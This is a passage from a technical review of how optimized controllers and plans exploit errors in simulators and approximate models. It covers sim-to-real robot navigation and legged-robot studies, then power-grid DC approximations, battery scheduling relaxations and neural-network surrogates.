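Striking cases are also the easiest to catch. Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to look at their simulated solutions regularly, and a body that vibrates across the floor is hard to miss. A program that tracks total energy would also flag the twitching swimmers. Small errors that favour the controller can pass both checks. Suppose a simulator sets the friction between tyres and road at 0.8 when the true value is 0.7, and a search tunes a shuttle bus to brake as late as possible from 20 m/s. The simulated bus stops in 25.5 metres. The real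 one needs 29.1 metres, plus another 2 if its brakes respond a tenth of a second later than the simulator assumes. With both errors, the real bus would stop more than 5 metres past its mark, even though the simulated run looked like ordinary braking.

Feldt's simulator simplified the brakes by leaving out the inertia of the hydraulic system, so they responded instantly. The controller set a new pressure every 10 metres, or every 0.1 seconds at the top landing speed of 100 m/s. At that speed, hydraulics that lagged by 0.2 seconds would be two commands behind. An evolved controller could have depended on instant brakes, and the simulated landings would not have revealed it.

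## Paired tests in simulation and on real robots

Paired tests include a real robot, unlike the case reports from physics engines. Engineers run the same controller in simulation and on the robot, from the same starting points, and compare the results. If they test several controllers, they can also see whether some lose more performance on the robot than others, as would happen if those controllers exploited simulator errors.

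### Nine controllers in a scanned room

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues tested nine navigation controllers on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot. The robot started in a room it had never seen and had to reach a point at a known distance and direction. At each step the controller could move the robot forward 25 cm, turn it 30 degrees left or right, or stop. A run succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 cm of the goal in at most 200 steps. A laser scanner tracked the robot's position to within about 7 cm.

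The room measured 6.5 by 10 metres. The team arranged cardboard boxes in three layouts and scanned each layout with a 3D camera to reproduce it in the simulator, Habitat. They tested nine controllers on five routes in each layout and repeated each test three times, for a total of 405 runs on the robot and 405 matching runs in simulation.

Each controller used one of three kinds of input (colour images, depth images, or depth estimated from colour) and was trained in one of three setups. In two setups, the simulated robot stopped when it hit something, and the simulator added random errors to its movements, larger in one setup than in the other. The third setup had no random errors and let the robot slide along obstacles.

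To compare the two sets of results, the team introduced the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient (SRCC). If controller i scores sᵢ in simulation and rᵢ on the robot, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all the controllers, then

SRCC = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[ Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(rᵢ − r̄)² ]

This is the Pearson correlation. A value of 1 means the real scores rise in a straight line with the simulated ones, while a value near 0 means a higher simulated score is no reason to expect a higher real one.

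The team began with the settings of the 2019 Habitat Challenge, a competition held entirely in simulation, and adapted the robot's size, camera and actions to the LoCoBot. All but one of the controllers succeeded in nearly every simulated run. Their success rates on the robot varied widely, and the SRCC for success was 0.18. The team also scored path efficiency, which is zero for a failed run and otherwise the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken. The SRCC for this score was 0.60, and 9 of the 36 pairs of controllers ranked in the opposite order on the robot.

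The SRCC of 0.18 is low partly because all eight controllers scored close to 100 per cent in simulation, which left little variation to correlate with their real-world scores. It shows that the simulated test did not separate good controllers from bad ones, but it does not show why.

### How sliding shortened the route

The team found that one reason was how Habitat handled collisions. When the simulated robot drove into an obstacle at an angle, Habitat slid it along the surface instead of stopping it. Many video games do the same because it makes steering smoother for human players.

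If the robot is touching a wall and the controller commands a 25 cm step at 30 degrees to it, the wall blocks only the part of the movement that points into it. The robot still slides 25 × cos 30°, or about 22 cm, along the wall, so the collision shortens the step by only about 3 cm. Training under this rule does little to teach a controller to turn away from a box or keep its distance, because the robot can head for the goal and scrape past the corner.

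Habitat also measured each step as a straight line from its start to its end, even where that line cut through an obstacle. This made the shortcut look even better, because the recorded route could be shorter than any route a robot could drive.

The real LoCoBot has bump sensors that stop it on contact. The same command to move forward leaves it in place, and if the controller keeps repeating the command, the robot stays stuck. The team capped each run at 40 collisions to protect the robot.

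### The same controllers without sliding

Kadian and colleagues then looked for the simulator settings with the highest SRCC. They tried sliding on and off, each with 11 levels of random movement error, and left the controllers unchanged. The best of the 22 combinations had no sliding and no movement error. It raised the SRCC from 0.18 to 0.844 for success and from 0.60 to 0.875 for path efficiency, and only five pairs of controllers still ranked in a different order in simulation than on the real robot.

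The published path efficiencies also show which controllers depended on sliding. The table averages these efficiencies by training setup. Its last two columns come from a larger simulated test in scanned homes, offices and other buildings.

| Training | Room, sliding on | Room, sliding off | Real robot | Buildings, sliding on | Buildings, sliding off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With sliding (3 controllers) | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
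| Without sliding (6 controllers) | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.46 |

In the original simulator of the room, the controllers trained with sliding scored 0.14 higher than the others. On the robot they still led, but only by 0.06, so a little over half of their lead in simulation was exploitation. In the buildings, switching sliding off lowered their scores by 0.27 and the others' by 0.17, since even a controller that never trained with sliding benefits from it whenever it brushes a wall. This comparison is rough, because only three controllers trained with sliding and they also trained without movement errors.

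The SRCC of 0.844 is probably too high, because the team chose the new settings that gave the best result for these nine controllers. It is also imprecise with so few controllers. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.844 runs from about 0.41 to 0.97, and the one around 0.18 runs from about −0.55 to 0.75. The real robot stops when it hits something, which is a separate reason to turn sliding off, but there is no such reason to turn off movement errors, since no real robot moves exactly as ordered. The team suspects that its model of these errors, taken from earlier measurements, did not fit the conditions in the room. Anyone who wanted to approve new controllers by their simulated scores would first need to check the SRCC with other controllers in another room.

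An engineer choosing by path efficiency would have picked the same controller with or without the correction. The best controller on the robot, at 0.74, came first in both the original simulator, by 0.81 to 0.80, and the corrected one, by 0.70 to 0.64.

### A known fault in later code

Sliding is still on by default in Habitat, although most researchers now switch it off. Five years after the LoCoBot study appeared in a journal, *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf, 2025) reported that sliding was on in the published code of FGPrompt, a controller that steers a robot to the place shown in a photograph.

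The FGPrompt design reached the goal in 83.6 per cent of simulated runs when it was retrained and tested with sliding, and in 31.7 per cent when both were done without it. These are two different controllers, and part of the gap exists because learning is harder when the robot keeps getting stuck. Testing the first controller without sliding removes that effect. Its success rate fell to 54.6 per cent, a drop of 29 percentage points. In most of its failures, the robot got stuck far from the goal and ran out of time.

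This controller still did much better than the one that had never trained with sliding, and another 100 million training steps without sliding raised its success rate to 65.7 per cent. Monaci and colleagues suggest that a robot that keeps getting stuck rarely sees the goal during training, so it does not learn to compare what it sees with the photograph. An unrealistic simulator can therefore be useful for the first stage of training even if it is a poor test of the result.

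The sliding setting also affected a conclusion about controller design. In the published results, FGPrompt scored 92 per cent and DEBiT 94 per cent. DEBiT is much larger, and its vision network was first trained to estimate camera positions, so the similar scores made that prior training look unnecessary. When Monaci and colleagues trained and tested both controllers without sliding, FGPrompt scored 31.7 per cent and DEBiT 81.7 per cent. They ran these comparisons only in simulation.

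### Two balancing rigs

A controller can also fail on hardware in a less distinctive way than sliding. Muratore and colleagues, who analysed the simulation optimization bias, tested controllers on two laboratory rigs. On the ball-balancer, two motors tilt a plate to bring a ball to the centre. On the cart-pole, a motor drives a cart along a rail to keep a pole upright.

Their method trains a controller with domain randomization and uses a stopping rule to decide when it has seen enough versions of the simulator:

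1. Train a candidate controller on a set of randomly drawn versions.
2. Draw several fresh sets of versions, and for each set train a copy of the candidate further on that set alone.
3. Compare each copy with the candidate on the copy's own versions. The copy has had the chance to specialize, so its lead estimates how much the candidate is missing.
4. Calculate an upper confidence limit for the average lead by repeatedly resampling the measured leads.
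5. Stop if the limit is below a chosen threshold. Otherwise, train a new candidate on more versions.

The team ran each controller 40 times on the ball-balancer (five times from each of eight starting positions) and 10 times on the cart-pole. As a baseline, it also trained controllers on a single nominal model that used the manufacturer's values for parameters such as mass and friction. These controllers solved both tasks in simulation, but on the hardware they failed all but two ball-balancer trials and every cart-pole trial. Controllers trained with domain randomization succeeded in most cases, including those from an older randomization method without the stopping rule, so the trials are evidence for randomization but not for the rule.

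Muratore and colleagues attribute such failures to an optimizer exploiting modelling errors. This fits the definition used so far, since the nominal controllers succeeded in simulation because the model was wrong. But this can happen in two ways. An error can make the task easier than it really is, as sliding does, or the controller can be tuned so closely to one set of values that any other set disrupts it, as with the optimal controller in Doyle's example. Such a controller is fragile, and an error in the opposite direction might have harmed its performance just as much.

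The evidence from the rigs points more towards fragility. In simulation, the nominal controllers worked over a narrower range of ball masses, friction values and delays than the randomized ones. The team could have settled the question by raising and lowering a suspect value and rerunning the unchanged controllers. A controller that benefits from friction set too low should do worse as friction rises towards its true value but not as it falls further, whereas a fragile controller should do worse in both directions.

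Neither failure has a confirmed cause. For the ball-balancer, the team suspected the friction coefficient. They described testing this by training controllers at other friction values, but considered it too slow to be worthwhile. On the cart-pole, all the controllers had a larger gap, which the team attributed to unmodeled effects between the rail and the cart's worn plastic gear.

### Less detail, better transfer

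*Rethinking Sim2Real* found, in trials with Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot, that controllers trained with less detailed physics worked better on the real robot. The controllers in this study use images from a depth camera to set a walking velocity once a second. The simple simulator moves the robot directly to the place where that velocity would take it, or leaves it where it is if something is in the way. In the detailed simulators, a walking program converts the velocity into forces at the leg joints, and a physics engine computes the robot's motion and its contacts with the ground 240 times a second.

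The team scanned a furnished lobby and ran each group of controllers 15 times in the real lobby. The table shows three of the groups. A near-collision means the robot came within 20 cm of an obstacle.

| Training simulator | Success in simulation | Success on Spot | Commands per real run | Near-collisions per real run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed (Habitat) | 60% | 40% | 108 | 41 |
| Detailed (iGibson) | 20% | about 67% | 77 | 13 |
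| Simple (Habitat) | 93% | 100% | 26 | 3 |

Spot walks with the manufacturer's own software, which is not public, so the team had to substitute another walking program. These simulators therefore modeled in detail a robot that walked differently from Spot. In simulation the substitute program could become unstable at high speed, which Spot's does not. The controllers learned to command low speeds, and on the real robot they often got stuck near furniture. This simulator error put the controllers at a disadvantage, and those trained in iGibson did far better on Spot than in simulation.

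Extra detail can also add errors that work in a controller's favour. A search can exploit an error only if the controller's actions can reach it. A simulator that moves the robot as a single body doesn't model the forces on its feet, so it has no errors in those forces to exploit. Simulating legs requires values for ground friction, contact stiffness, motor response and a walking program, which somebody must measure or guess. Any wrong value might reward an unrealistic movement. Controllers can become sensitive to small differences of this kind. Habitat and iGibson use the same physics engine, yet controllers for another four-legged robot, the A1, fell from 49.8 per cent success in the detailed version of Habitat to 22.3 per cent in the detailed version of iGibson.

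The sliding error occurred in a simple simulator, so simplicity alone does not prevent exploitation. The simple simulator in the Spot study did not allow sliding.

The simple simulator's speed could also explain the result. In a comparison on the A1, controllers trained in the simple simulator got about 500 million steps of experience in three days, while those trained in the detailed one got about 50 million in seven. The trials on Spot did not compare controllers with equal experience, so they do not show how much of the benefit came from simpler physics and how much from more practice. Some added realism did improve the simple simulator. The team measured the difference between commanded and actual velocity 6,000 times on Spot and added random errors of that size to the simulator, which raised path efficiency on the robot from about 83 to 88 per cent.

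*Rethinking Sim2Real* limits its advice to tasks such as navigation, where existing software can control the legs. A robot that must learn to walk or handle objects needs a simulator that models contact forces. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026), a position paper on humanoid robots, argues more broadly against realism, on the grounds that real-world constraints in the simulator stop a controller from exploring widely enough to learn well.

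### Motors, buttons and cans

Since 2025 several teams have tried to identify which simulator errors cause controllers to fail on real robots. Fey, Margolis and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation*, studied a robot arm that throws a ball as far as it can. The arm's motors drive the joints through harmonic gears, which add lag and hard-to-model friction. The team trained controllers in six versions of the simulator that differed only in how they modelled the motors, then ran the controllers on the real arm.

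With the standard motor model, the controller moved wildly on the real arm and did not throw the ball. Randomizing the motor parameters also produced unstable movements. Two better motor models gave promising throws in simulation, but the throws fell short on the real arm. The team's own model produced the longest real throws and the smallest gap between simulation and reality. It is a neural network that corrects the simulated motor forces so that the simulated joints move like the recorded ones.

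Since nothing else in the simulator changed, this is good evidence that errors in the motor model caused much of the gap. But each version produced a different controller, so the experiment does not show how much of any one controller's simulated throw depended on the error. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms via Simulator-Side Dynamics Normalization* (2026) uses a similar design for a four-legged robot. It keeps the reward, network and training settings fixed and changes only the leg model and the randomization of the leg parts.

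Fey and colleagues' simulator also did not model structural strength, an error that no motor model would fix. During development, fast movements overloaded the arm and broke it at two of its links. The team reinforced the arm and updated its weight in the simulator, but lists structural strength among the things still to model. Not all of the simulator's errors favoured the controller. When the team mounted the arm on a four-legged robot, it threw the ball about 20 metres, slightly further than in simulation.

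*HuGo* (2026) shows that a program can score well in simulation and still fail often on a real robot. In this study a language model writes control programs for a humanoid robot, revises them after simulated trials and keeps the best. The team ran the top three programs for each of two tasks 15 times each on the robot. Two of the button-pressing programs had succeeded in 90 per cent of simulated runs, but on the robot one succeeded 14 times and the other three times. The success rates of the three box-lifting programs fell from 78, 70 and 64 per cent in simulation to 67, 20 and 7 per cent on the robot.

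The worse button program walked to the right place, but the robot's hand stopped a few centimetres short of the button. The simulated hand reached its target, so a program that aimed exactly at the button got a perfect score in simulation. The language model then used trials on the real robot to revise the program so that the hand pressed further in and held for longer, and success rose from 20 to 90 per cent. The improvement is convincing evidence of the discrepancy, although the team corrected the program and not the simulator.

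The most precisely traced error in this recent work mainly lowered scores. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined simulated tasks in which a robot puts a can into a basket and lets go. The physics engine, PhysX, sometimes calculated that the can and the basket's thin wall overlapped by about 2 cm when they were not touching. It then removed the false overlap in a single 4-millisecond time step. Moving 21.5 mm in that time requires a speed of 5.4 m/s, so the can flew out and the benchmark recorded a failure.

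The cause was a constant in PhysX that sets the size below which it ignores triangles when calculating distances. Some pieces of the thin wall were too small to be counted. With a smaller constant, one controller succeeded in 98 of 100 new runs on five such tasks, up from 89. Five controllers also then ranked in the same order in simulation as on a real robot, which they had not done before.

The fault occasionally helped, since a can thrown into the air may land back in the basket. Zhou and colleagues replayed one controller's recorded actions while limiting how fast the engine could push the objects apart. Among the runs that originally had such a fault, 21 of the 40 failures became successes and 10 of the 19 successes became failures.

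### Gaps without a confirmed cause

Only a test on the real robot includes the errors nobody thought to model, such as a worn gear or an arm that breaks. A second simulator can still find some weaknesses at less expense. Unlike most such work, *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation* (2025) used both checks. It moved controllers for a four-legged robot with an arm between two simulators and then onto the robot. Extreme poses caused trouble in the simulators and on the hardware. Singh used only a second physics model, which exposed falls that the learned simulators had predicted in at most 0.2 per cent of episodes. This check would have missed any errors that both models share.

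A gap between simulated and real performance is not enough to identify its cause. Aljalbout and colleagues list typical symptoms of simulator errors, and several of them overlap. For example, a robot may undershoot its target because it learned from wrong dynamics parameters or because its battery voltage drops under load.

*IndustReal* (2023) trained controllers for assembly robots to insert pegs into holes. It warned that controllers can exploit inaccurate collision simulation that lets solid parts pass into each other, so it discouraged such overlaps during training. *Failure Forecasting Boosts Robustness of Sim2Real Rhythmic Insertion Policies* (2025) later found that the IndustReal method did well in simulation but much worse on a real robot, and attributed the difference to "sim-to-real gaps" in general. It is unknown whether overlapping parts contributed.

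Other studies isolate errors only in simulation. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) added stiffness to a simulated humanoid's joints, an effect missing from training. When commanded to walk at 0.8 m/s, controllers trained with ordinary domain randomization fell over or stood still. Trials on the real humanoid tested whether the paper's new training method transfers, but not whether joint stiffness causes the older method to fail.

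Attributing a performance loss to a particular simulator error requires at least three measurements of the same controller: in the original simulator, in a simulator without the error, and on the robot. Kadian and colleagues made all three for sliding, and Zhou and colleagues came close for the false contacts. The other hardware studies did not test their controllers in a corrected simulator.

Sometimes a controller fails on the real robot because of a faulty file rather than inaccurate simulated physics. In *From Festival Video to the Stage* (2026), a humanoid's dance controller performed excellently in simulation, but the real robot trembled, veered off course and fell. When the team exported the controller, random values from training had leaked into the settings stored with the neural network. The network itself was correct, so the team could repair the file in seconds without retraining.

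## Power grids and batteries: optimized plans rechecked in more accurate models

Robotics teams can test a doubtful controller on a real robot, but grid operators rarely allow such tests on a live network because a mistake can damage equipment or black out customers. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) rules out training RL controllers on the physical network. Most power-system evidence therefore comes from computing a plan in a simple model and rechecking it in a more accurate one.

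Rechecking an optimized plan in a more accurate model is the same test that revealed the missing walls in the village hall. Power engineers are well placed to use it because they derived their simple models from the accurate ones and know what they left out.

### What the DC approximation leaves out

Operators regularly decide how much each power station should generate. They want the cheapest set of outputs, called a dispatch, that meets demand without overloading any line. This problem is known as optimal power flow. Grids carry alternating current (AC), which makes the equations nonlinear. Take a line with resistance r and reactance x (the opposition to alternating current that comes from the line's magnetic field). It joins two buses, which are points where lines, generators and customers connect. If the voltages at the two ends are V₁ and V₂, and the first is ahead of the second in its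 cycle by an angle θ, the power entering and leaving the line is

P_in = bV₁V₂ sin θ + g(V₁² − V₁V₂ cos θ)

P_out = bV₁V₂ sin θ − g(V₂² − V₁V₂ cos θ)

with g = r/(r² + x²) and b = x/(r² + x²). The "DC" approximation, named for its resemblance to the equations of a direct-current circuit, replaces both with

P = θ/x

*Solutions of DC OPF are Never AC Feasible* (Baker, 2019) lists the reasons the DC approximation is usually close on transmission lines. Resistance is much smaller than reactance, voltages stay near their nominal values, and angles rarely exceed 30 degrees, so sin θ is close to θ and cos θ is close to 1. Reactive power, which flows back and forth without delivering energy but helps hold up the voltage, is small compared with the power delivered. The resulting problem is easy to solve, but the model leaves out losses, variation in voltage magnitude and reactive power.

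Baker proves that no dispatch satisfies both the DC model and the full AC equations. The theorem assumes that customers draw fixed amounts of power, that at least one line carries power, that all resistances and reactances are positive, and that the network's admittance matrix (the table of coefficients linking voltages to currents) is symmetric. The proof sums the power balance over all buses. In the DC model, all the power that enters a line comes out the other end, so the flows cancel and total generation equals total demand. In the AC equations, lines lose some power as heat, so total generation must exceed total demand.

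According to the theorem, every DC dispatch fails, whether or not it is optimal, so the result shows approximation error rather than exploitation.

Baker also argues that adding generation to cover the losses does not make a DC solution feasible, because its voltages and angles still violate the AC equations. The proof of this claim appears to omit the diagonal terms of the admittance matrix, which would cancel the terms the proof relies on. The argument from losses does not have this problem.

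### Two plants and one line

An invented example shows where exploitation can enter. A town uses 100 MW. Its own plant generates at $50.50 per MWh, and a distant plant generates at $50. The line from the distant plant to the town has resistance r = 0.02 and reactance x = 0.2 in per-unit terms, where one unit of power is 100 MW and one unit of voltage is the nominal voltage. Equipment at both ends of the line keeps the voltage at 1.

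For 100 MW from the distant plant, the DC model gives an angle of 0.2 radians and no loss. Under the full equations, that angle delivers only 97.4 MW. Delivering 100 MW takes a slightly larger angle, and the distant plant has to generate 102.1 MW.

| Source of the town's power | Hourly cost, DC model | Hourly cost, AC equations |
|---|---|---|
| Town plant only (baseline) | $5,050 | $5,050 |
| Distant plant only | $5,000 | $5,104 |
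| 25 MW distant, 75 MW town | $5,038 | $5,044 |

The DC optimizer buys all the power from the distant plant because transmission is free in its model. The model predicts a saving of $50 an hour, but the plan actually loses $54. The $104 difference is exploitation as defined earlier, because the error understates the cost of using the distant plant but not the cost of the baseline. The best plan under the AC equations imports only about 25 MW. If the town plant charged $55, the distant plant would be the right choice in both models, and the same error would do no harm.

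Losses rise roughly with the square of the flow, so sending 200 MW would lose 8.8 MW instead of 2.1 MW. Baker found the same trend in 5,000 random cases on a 14-bus test network, where the gap between DC and AC generation widened as demand grew.

Voltage can matter more than losses. Suppose the town has no source of reactive power. At 100 MW, its voltage drops 4.3 per cent below nominal. Above 226 MW, the AC equations have no solution, so the line cannot supply the town at any voltage. Yet at 230 MW the DC model gives an angle of 26 degrees, which is within the normal range. An optimizer using that model would load the line that heavily to import cheap distant power unless an engineer had set a lower limit.

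### Repairing the plan

Many grid operators compute a DC dispatch and then modify it until it satisfies the AC equations, according to a report from the US energy regulator that Baker cites. They may let one generator, at the "slack bus", make up the difference between planned generation and actual need. They may also add fictitious demand to the model to represent power losses.

Such repairs can make a plan feasible while the optimizer still exploits the model's error. If an engineer adds a fixed 2.1 MW of fictitious demand in the town, both plants look more expensive, but the distant one still looks cheaper, so the optimizer still chooses it. That choice will change only if the model assigns the losses to the plant that causes them.

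Johnson and Shin (2026), in *Quantifying the Cost of Restoring AC Feasibility for Approximate Optimal Power Flow*, estimated the smallest workable repair to the DC dispatch for each network in a large test collection. To rank the generators by how useful it was to move them, they solved the AC problem with a penalty on every change from the DC dispatch and relaxed the penalty step by step. They then freed the generators in that order, holding the others at their DC outputs, until the grid could meet all demand. On average, the freed generators made up 15.6 per cent of total capacity, and the repaired dispatch cost 1.10 per cent more than the AC optimum.

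Wrong physics may account for only part of that 1.10 per cent. Johnson and Shin repeated the procedure with a dispatch computed from the full AC equations but solved to a looser numerical tolerance. This dispatch still needed changes to 6.1 per cent of capacity and cost 0.42 per cent more. They also tested two convex relaxations, simplified versions of the AC problem that keep losses and reactive power. The dispatches from these relaxations needed slightly larger repairs than the DC model's, at about 17 per cent of capacity, but raised costs by only 0.68 and 0.78 per cent.

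These averages are best-case estimates, because the procedure lets voltages and reactive power adjust freely, whereas real repairs follow rules of thumb. To isolate the effect of exploitation, Johnson and Shin would also have had to repair some ordinary, unoptimized dispatches and compare the costs. An optimized plan probably needs more repair than an ordinary one, since it tends to load several lines exactly to their limits.

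The case for the DC model is weakening as computers improve. Johnson and Shin cite an AC problem with 78,484 buses that a graphics processor solves in about 16 seconds. But deciding which plants to switch on while satisfying the AC equations is still too hard to do routinely at that scale.

### A battery that charges and discharges at once

Battery scheduling has a much clearer case of exploitation. Prat, Lusby and Pinson (2025), in *Sufficient A Priori Conditions for the Linear Relaxation*, study a battery that buys and sells power at known prices. Leaving out self-discharge, their model is

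s_t = s_{t−1} + Δt · (η_C · c_t − d_t / η_D)

profit = sum over t of Δt · price_t · (d_t − c_t)

Here s_t is the stored energy after period t, c_t and d_t are the charging and discharging power, Δt is the length of a period, and η_C and η_D are the charging and discharging efficiencies. A real battery cannot charge and discharge at the same time, so c_t or d_t has to be zero in every period. Enforcing this rule usually takes an on-off variable for each period, which can make large problems very slow to solve. Many planners therefore drop the rule and solve the remaining linear problem, called the relaxation.

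Suppose both efficiencies are 0.9, the maximum power is 1 MW in each direction, and the battery is full. The price is −$40 per MWh, so the market pays customers to take power. A full battery can't store any more, but the relaxed model lets it charge at 1 MW while discharging at 0.81 MW. In an hour, charging adds 0.9 MWh and discharging removes 0.81/0.9 = 0.9 MWh, so the battery stays full. It takes a net 0.19 MW from the grid, turns it into heat, and earns $7.60 an hour while the price stays at that level.

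A real battery could earn $4.20 of this by alternating between charging and discharging, but the remaining $3.40 is physically impossible to earn. It would discharge for 27 minutes of the hour and charge for 33, ending full again after taking a net 0.105 MWh from the grid. This would wear the battery out faster, a cost the model also omits.

The false plan can also disrupt later decisions. If the battery were half full and its control software subtracted the discharge command from the charge command, it would charge at 0.19 MW. It would gain 0.17 MWh every hour while the plan showed a constant level. The battery might then be full when the price fell further.

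The numbers also show when the trick pays. Charging at power c and discharging at ηc, where η = η_C · η_D is the round-trip efficiency, leaves the stored energy unchanged and earns

−price · (1 − η) · c

per hour. This is positive only if the price is negative and the battery has losses. Prat and colleagues call the relaxation exact if at least one of its best plans never charges and discharges at the same time. They prove that it is exact if the round-trip efficiency is 1 or if no price is negative. When all prices are above zero and the battery has losses, every best plan obeys the rule.

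The relaxation can also be exact when prices are negative. If the price is −$40 per MWh for a single hour, an empty 10 MWh battery earns the maximum of $40 by charging at its full 1 MW, and discharging at the same time would only reduce that. The battery needs 10/0.9, or about 11, hours to fill, so burning energy during a short spell of negative prices gains nothing. Prat and colleagues develop similar conditions, based on charging time and the length of negative-price spells, that a planner can check before solving the problem. They also show that only periods with negative prices need the on-off variables.

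Batteries in a network face a local price, the cost of supplying one more MWh at their location. *Further Discussions on Sufficient Conditions for Exact Relaxation of Complementarity Constraints* (2015) gives an example in which a battery in the relaxed model charges and discharges at once unless the local price meets a certain condition. *Sufficient Conditions for the Exact Relaxation of Complementarity Constraints for Storages* (2023) derives broader conditions that held in its tests even at very negative local prices.

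A schedule drawn up by hand would never charge and discharge at the same time, so it would not benefit from the missing rule. The optimizer solves a linear problem exactly, so it exploits the missing rule whenever that pays. Negative prices are becoming more common as renewable generation grows, which makes the old assumption of positive prices less safe.

### Optimizing over a neural network

Some researchers replace the power-flow equations with a neural network trained on solved cases. *Enhanced Optimal Power Flow Using a Trained Neural Network Surrogate* (2026), for example, uses a network to supply the voltages and leaves the rest of the optimization problem unchanged. Good average accuracy can be misleading, because small voltage errors can cause large violations of the power balance. *Physics-Informed but Not Physics-Consistent* (2026) found this with four network designs. On the line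 in the two-plant example, a 1 per cent error in one voltage changes the computed reactive power by about 5 megavars (the unit of reactive power). On a line with a tenth of the impedance, the same error changes it by about 50 megavars.

Parker (2026), in *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, used an optimizer to look for a graph neural network's worst errors. The network was trained on 48,600 solved cases from a 14-bus grid. Its mean squared error was 0.0003 on those cases and 0.7 on the inputs the optimizer found. The largest error in reactive power was 3.7 units, or 370 megavars if one unit is 100 megavars.

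Parker also searched for the smallest change to a training case that would make the network predict an acceptable voltage, at least 0.94, when the true voltage was 0.90 or lower. The search succeeded in 64 of 90 attempts, and most of the successes required changing at most two inputs. In one case, lowering a single generator's voltage setting by 0.04 was enough. An optimizer that minimized cost could exploit such errors, because a forbidden plan would look permissible. The experiment doesn't show that it would find them, however, because Parker's optimizer was searching for errors rather than low-cost plans.

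Cho, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neural Approximations for Bilevel Adversarial Problems in Power Grids*, come closer to showing this. They looked for the combination of line failures that would force a grid operator to disconnect the most customers. A neural network predicted the disconnected load for any combination, and an optimizer picked the combination with the highest prediction. They then recalculated that combination's effect with the AC equations and compared the result with the worst case found by checking every combination.

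On the 14-bus grid, the network's median error on randomly chosen cases was 0.58 per cent, and its maximum was 3 per cent. Cho and colleagues rechecked up to ten of the optimizer's top candidates and kept the worst, but it still fell short of the true worst case by 4.3 per cent on average. The largest shortfall was 48.9 per cent, so an operator relying on the optimizer could have prepared for a failure only about half as serious as the true worst case.

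If every prediction had been within 3 per cent of the truth, the chosen combination could have fallen short of the true worst case by at most about 6 per cent. A shortfall of 48.9 per cent means that the prediction for one or the other was off by at least 32 per cent. That is more than ten times the largest error in the random test, although that test's box plot may omit a few outliers.

Only an error at the chosen combination would count as exploitation. Cho and colleagues describe both kinds of failure but do not report how often each occurred. When they also required the optimizer's solution to satisfy an approximate form of the AC equations, the largest shortfall dropped to 19.6 per cent. This suggests that predictions that were too high were part of the problem, though the new version also allowed for predictions that were too low.

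The shortfall grew when the training data covered the failures poorly. On a 118-bus grid where many lines rarely failed in the data, the shortfall averaged 17.5 per cent without the physical constraints and 11.2 per cent with them. A more useful accuracy test would look for the largest error among the plans that the neural network accepts as feasible, as *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (2022) does.

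### Practice grids for reinforcement learning

The French grid operator RTE built an open simulator, Grid2Op, so that researchers could train RL controllers without a real network. Every five simulated minutes, the controller can switch lines, rearrange connections inside a substation or change the output of generators, while lines fail and demand varies. Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, describe the competitions that RTE has run with Grid2Op since 2019. They note that many older methods for rearranging a grid rely on the DC approximation, which ignores transmission losses. The simulator uses the AC equations, so a controller trained in it cannot exploit that omission.

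*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard tasks built on Grid2Op with several grid operators, lists some of the simulator's other simplifications. Grid2Op disconnects a line after a few steps of overload, whereas real operators do everything they can to prevent overheating. It also lets the controller connect any component to any busbar in a substation. Real equipment often does not allow this, so a controller could come to depend on a connection that doesn't exist in the real grid.

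There seems to be no published case of an RL controller exploiting a flaw in Grid2Op. A copy of its change log kept by the software security firm Safety lists a repaired bug that could make a generator's output negative, but includes no report of a controller exploiting it. In Marchesini and colleagues' tests on the 36-bus and 118-bus grids, no standard algorithm kept the grid running for more than 29 per cent of a simulated month on average, even with help from rules based on operators' practice. A trick that kept the grid running would have produced a high score, so these results give no sign of an easy loophole. Better algorithms may still find one, as agents did late in the hide-and-seek experiment.

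### From a fast model to OpenDSS

*LLM-Based Hierarchical Coordinated Control with Continuation-Aware Policy Learning* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the most informative comparison of trained controllers. The controllers run a virtual power plant, which is a group of solar panels, batteries, electric cars and heating and cooling systems that one operator manages together. The training simulator treats the whole group as connected to a single point. He and colleagues tested the unchanged controllers in OpenDSS, a more detailed simulator that calculated voltages, losses and network limits on a model of a distribution feeder. Weather, demand and starting conditions were the same in both simulators.

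One controller, trained by "end-to-end" RL, sets the power of every device itself. The other three choose a priority for each resource every half hour and leave the details to a conventional optimizer. The first of these is a small neural network trained by RL, the second is a language model with no training on the task, and the third, He and colleagues' own method, is the same language model after RL training.

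| Controller | Cost, training simulator | Cost, OpenDSS | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained language model | 34,025 | 36,876 | 8.4% |
| End-to-end RL | 33,785 | 37,816 | 11.9% |
| RL choosing priorities | 30,685 | 33,515 | 9.2% |
| Trained language model | 30,942 | 32,679 | 5.6% |

Costs rose for all four controllers, including the untrained language model, which had no chance to adapt to the training simulator. Its increase of 2,851 is a useful baseline for the effect of simulator error without exploitation, so a cost increase alone does not show that a controller exploited the simulator.

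Compared with the untrained model, only end-to-end RL shows exploitation. It was 240 cheaper than that model in the training simulator but 940 more expensive in OpenDSS, so the simulator's errors made it look about 1,180 cheaper than it was, relative to the untrained model. The RL controller that chose priorities was about 3,340 cheaper in the training simulator and 3,360 cheaper in OpenDSS, so none of its advantage came from the simulator's errors. The trained language model's advantage grew from about 3,080 in the training simulator to 4,200 in OpenDSS.

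The ranking also changed. The RL controller that sets priorities ranked first in the training simulator, but in OpenDSS it cost 2.6 per cent more than the trained language model.

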